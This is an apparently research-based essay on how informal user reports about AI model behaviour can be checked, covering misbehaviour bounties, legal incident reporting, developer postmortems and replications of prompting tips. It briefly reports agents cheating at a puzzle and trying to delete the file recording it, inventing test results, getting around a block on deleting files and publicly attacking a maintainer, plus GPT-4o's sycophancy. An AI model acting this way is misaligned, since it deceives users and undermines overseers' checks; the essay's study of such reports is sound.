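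Such a system could also record the total number of appointments, which would let the hospital calculate reporting rates. Suppose the hospital received 40 reports of mistakes from 2,000 appointments that involved scheduled medicines, and 10 from 8,000 other appointments. The reporting rates would be 2% and 0.125%. Neither would be the true error rate, because staff would still miss some mistakes. But if staff were about equally likely to report both kinds of mistake, the hospital could conclude that the program was about 16 times as error-prone when it dealt with scheduled medicines.

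Dai and colleagues base their case partly on social media, where complaints prompted OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. They also warn that social media favours problems that make funny or shocking posts. Even a serious fault may never attract attention if it affects a small group of users and makes a dull post.

Evidence from cloud computing supports the claim that automated monitoring misses many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This shows that a company that ignored human reports would miss many real problems. Because the figure is a share of incidents, not of reports, it doesn't show how many false alarms the company would have to investigate to find them. Faults in a cloud service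 may also be easier to recognise than a subtle change in a model's behaviour.

In flaw disclosure, a related proposal, outsiders report a specific fault to the people who can fix it, as security researchers do with software. Dai and colleagues credit Longpre and colleagues (2025) with reviewing existing methods and the law and providing a sample reporting procedure. Dai and colleagues say that flaw disclosure usually deals with each report separately, while aggregated reporting looks for patterns. Separate reports can be enough to show that a behaviour exists, but claims about how often it occurs need aggregated reports and a denominator.

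Some organisations have offered rewards, or bounties, to encourage disclosure. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers offer them for reports of bias and safety problems, because outsiders had little incentive to look for faults and no formal way to report them. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five bias bounty programmes, and Twitter was the only company that had run one for its own AI tool. The obstacles listed in the survey include the work of checking claims and the risk of receiving many false reports.

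### Collections that checked their submissions

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a bounty for examples of misbehaviour by AI agents in August and September 2025. It received 295 submissions and gave prizes to nine (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, *Misalignment Bounty*, 2025). Each entrant had to supply a prompt and a packaged computer environment so the organisers could run the scenario themselves. They ran it with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, used a language model to search the logs for misbehaviour, and then reviewed the examples by hand.

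The top prize winner had asked the agent to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between stacks. The winner's prompt instructed the agent to work out every move itself, without programming, but the agent wrote a short program that produced all 255 moves. When the puzzle software detected cheating and created a file to record it, the agent tried to delete the file.

The 3.1% is not a confirmation rate, because the judges also considered whether an example was new, easy to explain and likely to go viral. They could reject a genuine case of misbehaviour because it was dull or familiar. Entrants could also refine their prompts until the agent misbehaved, so the winning examples don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In one winning scenario, an agent had to choose between destroying and releasing another agent, whose threats and pleas were scripted.

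Turtayev and colleagues did not test variations of the prompts, although they published the submissions so that others could. Without such tests, it is hard to know which part of a scenario caused the behaviour. The Tower of Hanoi prompt, for example, also mentioned a limited budget and told the agent to avoid overthinking. Someone could run the prompt many times with and without those lines to see whether they had encouraged the agent to take a shortcut.

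The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched for AI misbehaviour that users had already posted about. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They kept only those with an image or a link to a shared conversation, and looked for signs that a model had concealed something or acted against its user's wishes.

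| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

About 0.5% of the posts that passed the first screening were accepted as credible. That screening was deliberately generous, and many of the posts it let through may have been jokes, general discussion or complaints without enough evidence, so the low share does not mean that 99.5% of complaints about scheming were false. Duplicates could also inflate a simple count, since more than a fifth of the 895 accepted posts repeated an incident already in the collection.

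The language model Claude Opus 4.6 gave the scores, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of two human experts on 52 posts. Agreement was 0.77 between the model and the experts' combined judgement, and 0.70 between the two experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the model read the posts much as an expert would, but a forged screenshot can fool an expert too. The researchers investigated the background of some incidents but did not rerun or verify all of them. Nearly three quarters of the 698 incidents had the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubts about credibility.

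The best-supported cases are still useful as evidence that a behaviour can occur. In the only incident to score 8, an agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to behave that way. Other users posted evidence of agents that invented test results or got around a block on deleting files.

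The reason an agent misbehaved is often less clear. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have pursued a goal of its own or misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they accept that the boundary is blurred. They also say that a lack of ability might explain the most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases, better than scheming does.

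Their most striking result is that the number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. Comparing the two increases works rather like the proportional reporting ratio, because it adjusts for the growth in online discussion. It doesn't adjust for the growth in the use of AI agents, which have more opportunities than chatbots to delete files or ignore restrictions. Several popular agents appeared during those five months, and users may also have become more likely to post good evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations from a real increase in models' tendency to scheme.

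Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports of suspected drug reactions from patients. They found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents, so searching X can find practitioner reports that news-based collections miss.

### What developers must report by law

Authorities have started to require some reports from developers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (June 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues described the main legal duties as they stood in mid-2026.

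The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reports are due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. But the definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same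 definition.

Most practitioner reports fall well below these thresholds. A developer would not normally have to report that its programming agent had deleted a test and lied about it, even if thousands of users had complained. The laws may reveal some severe incidents, but they would also have to cover minor incidents and require figures on use, as California does for self-driving cars, to show how often models misbehave.

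## User complaints that developers investigated

The law covers so few practitioner reports that developers mostly decide whether anyone investigates them. Developers are well placed to investigate because they have the version history, the server records and sometimes the conversations themselves. A company's published findings are close to a follow-up study of an informal report. In one such account from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, the company confirmed that users had noticed a real problem.

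### Flattery from GPT-4o

In late April 2025, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

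Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its test suites and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings and behaviour. Both generally gave good results. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and it gave the good test results more weight than the staff's vague concerns.

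The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. That preference may also have helped cause the fault. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to make the model sycophantic, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If that is right, OpenAI had trained the model partly on the kind of approval that the A/B test later measured.

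OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded, partly from user feedback, that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company did not publish a measure of how much more sycophantic the model had become, but the change was evidently large enough for people to notice in ordinary conversations.

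OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers, and it promised to block future launches based on such judgements even when A/B tests look good. That the testers were right once is weak evidence for this policy, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and doesn't say what the testers thought of the others. If they had found every update slightly off, their unease about this one was not evidence of a problem. The policy may still be sensible, because delaying a launch for closer checks usually does less harm than releasing a harmful update and then withdrawing it.

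### Three bugs in Claude at once

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three bugs.

The longest-lasting of the three bugs sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug corrupted the output of some servers using Google's TPU chips, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. The third was a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip.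 It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users contradicted one another. One person could correctly complain of stray Thai characters while another correctly said that Claude was working normally. These contradictory reports came from several overlapping faults, though they looked like noise.

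Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, which the company attributes partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A small share of misrouted requests is also hard to detect with any test suite, although a user who receives one of the bad answers can see that something is wrong with it. Suppose Claude normally passes 60% of the tasks and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by about half a point, and by the sample-size rule it would take about 167,000 runs per arm to detect the drop. At 16%, the score falls by almost ten points, and about 430 runs per arm are enough.

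Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers that users complained about.

Anthropic admitted the problems in stages. By 30 August it had acknowledged 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Opus 4.1. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) called this notable because user complaints about degraded quality often turn out to be unfounded. That first notice offered no support for complaints about Sonnet 4, but on 9 September Anthropic confirmed in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that a bug had affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. It also thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate the faults.

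### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In the spring of 2026, many developers complained that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a widespread suspicion that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to control costs or free up computing power for its next model. Another theory was that users had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

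The three causes that Anthropic identified on 23 April were in effect at different times.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

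Anthropic knew from its tests that the first change would make answers slightly worse, but thought the shorter waits were worth it. Many users disagreed. The company added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default.

The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug made the program keep clearing it at every later step, so Claude increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. Some also complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because it stopped the program from reusing text that had already been processed.

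Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. Many of its staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Once the reasoning bug appeared, an unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested public versions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. An outsider who tried to reproduce it could easily have failed too, because testers normally start a fresh session and this bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

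A fault of this kind is also hard to detect from the number of complaints. Suppose, with invented figures, that people start a million sessions a day and complain about one in a thousand. If a bug affects 1% of sessions and makes complaints about them five times as likely, the daily total rises from 1,000 to 1,040, which could easily be random variation. Complaints about the affected sessions rise from 10 to 50, but the company can't count those separately until someone works out what the sessions have in common. A report that mentions the idle hour helps with that, unlike another post saying "Claude has got worse". Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

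The third change, the length limit, is the only one for which Anthropic gave a figure. When it tested the system prompt line by line with a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic didn't say how many others it ran, and the worst result of several tends to exaggerate the harm. The limit was in place for only four days, so it can't explain the complaints from March.

Outside measurements don't settle how large the overall decline was. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. The team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, but the article doesn't explain how the team combined them into one number. The article also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability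 in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests show almost no decline between the two models.

### A complaint turned into data

Most users could compare the current Claude Code only with their memories of how it had behaved before. According to a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Issue* (2026), the program keeps session logs for 20 days by default. A team at the chip company AMD had kept its logs longer. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI there, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command).

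Claw Times reports that the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. The team also used a script to catch behaviour such as stopping too early or asking for unnecessary permission. The script recorded no cases before 8 March and about ten a day from then until the end of the month. The lack of earlier cases is informative only if the team also checked its older logs for the same behaviour. The team linked these changes to a drop of about 67% in Claude's reasoning depth by late February.

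Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed the claim about reasoning. Anthropic had stopped displaying the reasoning to users in February, and he said that logs on users' computers no longer contained it even though the model still reasoned as before. He acknowledged two changes that could have affected reasoning. The model began setting its own reasoning length on 9 February, and the default effort fell in early March. Cherny's objection doesn't affect the count of files read, because the logs record file reads even when they omit the reasoning.

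Another commenter pointed out that a reported 117% rise in corrections for "ownership-dodging" was a rise from 6 to 13, in more than 18,000 prompts. If the two periods were equally busy, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Another suspected that the team's own code had become harder to work on because dozens of AI agents had been rapidly adding to it. Claude had also largely written the report itself, which one reader compared to asking a broken calculator to check its answers.

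InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the report closely matched the three causes Anthropic later identified. The dates fit less well, because the report appeared before Anthropic introduced the length limit, and the behaviour the script caught began 18 days before the reasoning bug. That leaves the lower default effort, but a commenter claiming to be the report's author said the effort setting was at its maximum. If so, none of the three causes explains the decline in early March. The commenter claimed instead that Anthropic had reduced reasoning according to load and hidden it so that customers wouldn't notice. The logs can't establish that, and Anthropic denies intentionally degrading its models.

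Another user in the *Issue* thread tried something close to a withdrawal test by setting effort to the maximum and switching off the new variable reasoning. Claude then seemed to work as well as before March, though it used up the token allowance 40% faster. The user judged this by feel. Running the same saved tasks several times under both settings would have made it a proper experiment.

Sceptics replied that an independent tracker, which tested Claude Code on programming tasks every day, showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence against the complaints because the tracker used 50 tasks a day, which gives a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, and an automated test is unlikely to leave a session idle for an hour. Results pooled over a longer period are more sensitive. Earlier in the year, qwesr123 had noted in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that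 the same tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month.

### Whether GPT-4 declined in 2023

An earlier dispute shows that a measured decline can still be hard to interpret. In the first half of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save money. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions, which was possible because OpenAI still offered both. Claude Code's users could not make such a comparison so easily in 2026.

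In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%. The breakdown of the answers suggests a change in how the model guessed rather than a collapse in mathematical ability.

| Numbers in the test | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 98% | 2% |
| Composites (non-primes) only | 70% | almost 100% |
| Equal mix | 84% | 51% |

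In June the model called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites. The first version of the study tested only primes, so the drop in accuracy looked even larger. A critical response, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composites and found that the March version had almost always guessed "prime". Those composites had no small factors, while many of the ones that Chen and colleagues later added were even or had other obvious factors, which probably explains why the March model did better on them.

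On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. People who copied the code by hand would therefore have seen an improvement, even though software that ran the answers automatically would have broken.

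*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the study showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt). It also accepts that this is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working. For example, in March, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on the study's prime-number questions from 60% to 84%, so anyone who posted the instruction as a tip then would have been right. By June the same instruction made almost no difference, because the model usually ignored it and gave a one-word answer.

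Users were therefore right that GPT-4 had changed, but calling it "worse" was too general. It improved on some tasks, such as answering questions by searching Wikipedia, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying that it was very difficult to give an overall verdict. The study offered no evidence that OpenAI had weakened the model deliberately. OpenAI denied doing so, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

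### The winter break hypothesis

That December, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional". Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December.

Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task under two system prompts, one with a date in May and one with a date in December. Willison quotes his results, in which the 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in four million times.

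This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference on that task, but most of the hypothesis remains untested. Lynch compared two months on one task, and a 5% shorter answer is not necessarily incomplete, nor does it explain why a model would refuse to finish. The experiment also compared two dates given to the same model, so it could not show whether the model had become lazier since the autumn.

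CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. Their attempts were also inconclusive, because Lynch's figures imply that a repeat of his test would need about 140 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A quick rerun with 20 answers per group would probably miss it. OpenAI took the complaint seriously, but the seasonal explanation for it remains unproven.

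### An inconclusive search and a quick answer

OpenAI also investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, by Tibo and the Codex team (2025), reports no conclusive evidence of a large fault that would explain a steady decline. It attributes the complaints to gradual changes in behaviour and several smaller faults, some of which the team had already fixed.

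The search missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a user describes a bug that had been in Codex since a release on 1 October. The user reported it on 8 January 2026 with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements of its effect, and a fix followed the next day. The bug may not have caused the October complaints, but the case shows that a developer's inconclusive investigation doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, and that an outsider can sometimes find what the developer missed.

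Such complaints are difficult to investigate as a group because they often describe different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person calls the tool almost unusable even for the smallest tasks, while others say it keeps freezing and ask whether the service is down. A developer who counted every "me too" as support for the first complaint would overestimate the evidence for a decline in quality.

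A case from July 2026 was easier to resolve. After a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that this typically happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer without the usual protections. The model tried to change the setting that identifies the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. A few reports were enough to justify the investigation because the harm was serious and lost files are hard to mistake for ordinary variation. The statement gives no rate, so users can't judge from it how likely this is to happen to them.

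### Right about the change, less often about the cause

In the cases that developers confirmed, users were right that something had gone wrong but less reliable about the cause. Many blamed the 2023 changes in GPT-4 on deliberate cost-cutting, but the study provided no evidence for this. Anthropic denied throttling, which contradicts a similar theory about the 2025 bugs.

The spring 2026 case is less clear-cut. Cherny described the lower default effort as a good balance between intelligence, speed and cost. The company told Nolan in a statement that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but insisted that the problems had specific technical causes. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a shortage of computing power as part of the motive for lowering the default.

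The claim that "something changed" is also easy to get right, because AI companies alter their products so often that an investigator can usually find a recent change near the start of any wave of complaints. Suppose a search turns up a plausible cause for 90% of real declines and 60% of imagined ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the decline was real by only 1.5. The evidence is stronger if the problem goes away when the company reverses the change. Anthropic didn't say in its account of the Claude Code faults whether complaints fell after each fix, and one user quoted by Nolan still found the tool barely usable after all three fixes.

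Published postmortems also over-represent complaints that proved right, because a company has more to write about when it finds a fault. If a developer investigated 40 waves of complaints, found a fault behind four and published only those four, readers would see only complaints that proved right, when the true share was 10%. The inconclusive report on Codex is an exception. Postmortems can also understate how often complaints are right, because some real faults never attract enough complaints to prompt an investigation and investigators miss others. To estimate how often such complaints are right, outsiders would need a list of every investigation a company opened over some period, including those that found nothing.

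## Controlled tests of popular prompting tips

Anyone with access to a model can test a prompting tip by running the same tasks with and without it. Researchers have done this for several well-known tips, some from social media posts and others from research papers.

### Offering the model money

In late 2023, a social media post claimed that a model gives better responses if the user offers to tip it. Salinas and Morstatter began testing this in December for *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). They asked GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive or a comment was toxic. The table shows the models' accuracy when the prompt ended with different offers.

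| Offer | Llama 2 (small) | Llama 2 (medium) | Llama 2 (large) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "I won't tip by the way" | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

Offering a tip clearly helped only the smallest model, whose accuracy rose by almost 11 points at $10. The offer made the largest Llama model worse, by 8 points at $1,000, and hardly affected GPT-3.5. The money may not have mattered even for the smallest model, because its accuracy also rose to 49.4% when the researchers merely turned the question into a command. All the tasks had short answers, so the study couldn't show whether promising a tip makes long answers more thorough.

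Offers of money don't seem to help newer models either. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it ruled out payment. With 3,680 answers in each condition, the study would probably have detected an average change of about 3 points. But accuracy on four of the tasks was already 90% or more, which left little room for improvement.

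Belotti and colleagues argue that a model has no effort to adjust, because the text of a prompt doesn't alter the procedure that produces the answer. That goes too far for models that reason before answering, since they can reason for longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a "max effort" prompt lengthened a model's reasoning by 10% to 15% on average, with similar or slightly better accuracy. The payment experiment also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and counted longer responses as wrong, so a model that responded to the offer by reasoning for much longer could have scored lower.

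### Five techniques retested in 2024

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (June 2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff retested five published claims about how prompts affect reasoning. Many questions in the standard benchmarks were ambiguous, incorrect or badly formatted, so the researchers hand-picked 150 sound ones from each of five benchmarks. They gave all 750 to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

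The most extravagant claim was about emotional appeals. Li and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts and advertised a relative improvement of 115%. A relative figure can make a small change sound large, since a rise from 2% to 4.3% is also an improvement of 115%. Li and colleagues also focused on the best of the 11 phrases they tried. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the published results over all the phrases, the relative gain was 4.42% on one set of tasks and 2.58% overall. In their own test they measured a 1% improvement, which was not statistically significant.

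Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, tested GPT-3.5 on nine hard tasks with six encouraging phrases, such as "Your correct answer is much appreciated!" Average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 60.0%. Counting only the best phrase for each task gives 64.6%, so this selection more than doubles the apparent gain. A single task, tracking seven shuffled objects, accounted for over 40% of the 3.4-point average gain. Critical phrases, such as "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes", also raised the average, to 58.5%, so the benefit did not depend on kindness.

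The other claims in the 2024 replication fared as follows:

- **Step-by-step prompting.** Kojima and colleagues (2022) had reported an average improvement of about 36% from adding "Let's think step by step". The replication found an average improvement of 0%. The larger Llama 3 model did significantly worse on one benchmark, by 11.3 points, but with 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two should look significant by chance.
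- **Expert roles.** B. Xu and colleagues (2023) had claimed that telling a model it is an expert could "drastically" improve its answers. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not significant.
- **Re-reading.** X. Xu and colleagues (2024) had reported gains of 2.7 points on GPT models from stating the question twice. In the replication, both Llama 3 models improved significantly, but no other model clearly did.
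- **The user's education.** Perez and colleagues (2022) had suggested that models give worse answers to users who seem uneducated. Accuracy fell by about 1% whether the prompt introduced the user as a renowned biologist or as someone who had left school after third grade.

### What the null results leave open

The replication is strong evidence against the advertised gains but weak evidence against modest ones. The largest gain it found from emotional appeals was 8.7 points, or 13 more correct answers out of 150, by the smaller Llama 3 model on one benchmark. This gain was not statistically significant. By the sample-size rule, reliably detecting a change of that size at a success rate near 60% would take about 500 tasks per arm.

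Pooling the benchmarks helps, but not enough to settle every claim. With 750 tasks and an accuracy of about 80%, a comparison for one model can reliably detect a change of about 6 points. The gain originally claimed for re-reading was less than half that, so the lack of a significant gain on GPT-3.5 doesn't contradict it. The small gain from emotional appeals that Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the original data is also compatible with the 1% they measured themselves.

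Their analysis may also have missed small effects, because the reported statistics are consistent with a test that does not compare the two prompts task by task.

### Emotional appeals since the replication

Later work on factual questions also found small changes. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to questions for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy was about 90% without them, and the relative change ranged from a fall of 0.1% to a rise of 2.2%. They did no significance tests, so these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini also wrote most of the emotional phrases, and the results may not apply to other models.

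Appeals for effort look more useful in writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models the work was for a competition, and some prompts also stressed the competition's importance and the need to perform well. Three model judges, who did not see the appeals, preferred the work written with an appeal in 76.8% of the comparisons they did not call a tie. The effect was significant in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

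The same study tested whether rewards could motivate the models. It first found which outcomes each model said it preferred, such as saving lives in one country instead of another, and then offered to fund one of them if the model's work won. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons with work done for a less preferred one, which is no better than chance. The results on payment were similar, although the appeal for effort shows that a prompt could change the models' writing.

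It is less clear whether human readers would find the writing better. With the appeal, essays were 17 words longer on average and failure reports 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer work. The appeal also raised scores for qualities such as depth of argument and fluency, but another language model gave those scores. A practitioner who says that an appeal produces a better essay may therefore be right, even if the same appeal does not improve accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

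### Expert roles change the style more than the accuracy

The tip to assign roles to models spread early. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that included the instruction "Act as a {role}". The study tested expert roles on nine open-weight models and 27 tasks with checkable answers. Depending on the model and the type of role, expert roles had a positive or non-significant effect on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Many of these effects were non-significant, so the result is better evidence that expert roles are usually harmless than that they help.

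Irrelevant details sometimes did more damage. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by up to almost 30 points. That figure comes from the worst of 12 names or six colours on a task, so it overstates the harm a typical name or colour would do, just as choosing the best emotional phrase overstates the benefit of a typical one. It still shows that a seemingly harmless detail can sometimes lower accuracy a great deal.

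Studies of expert roles often disagree because they measure different things. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a short expert description lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%, and longer descriptions lowered it to 66.3%. But on a test of open-ended answers scored by a model, expert descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, and lowered them in mathematics, programming and humanities.

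Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, show how an answer can seem more expert without being more accurate. They asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions, with and without expert roles, and had another model score the answers out of five. The third column shows the results when software chose a suitable role for each question.

| Quality | No role | Matched expert role |
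|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.38 |

The role made answers longer and more technical but harder to read, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. It slightly improved answers to requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but worsened explanations, such as how interest rates affect inflation. Users could therefore reasonably disagree about the tip, depending on whether they mainly want advice or plain explanations.

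### Politeness and the difference between one question and many

Tests of politeness seem to contradict each other. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 80.8% of questions correctly when prompts began with very polite remarks and 84.8% when they began with very rude ones, such as "I know you are not smart, but try this". Yin and colleagues (2024) had reported that rude prompts often produced worse answers.

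The rudeness result comes from only 50 questions, so the gap of 4 points amounts to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran the set ten times under each tone and found the difference highly significant. But their test compared runs rather than questions, so it shows that the gap would probably reappear with these 50 questions, but not that it would appear with another 50.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested wording from the same study on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions in six subjects. Very rude prompts did slightly worse than neutral or very polite ones in most comparisons, but only four of the 54 differences within single subjects were significant, and two or three would be expected by chance. With the subjects grouped into sciences and humanities, every difference was under 2 points. GPT-4o itself was not tested and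 might still do better with rude prompts, but these results make a general rule about politeness unlikely.

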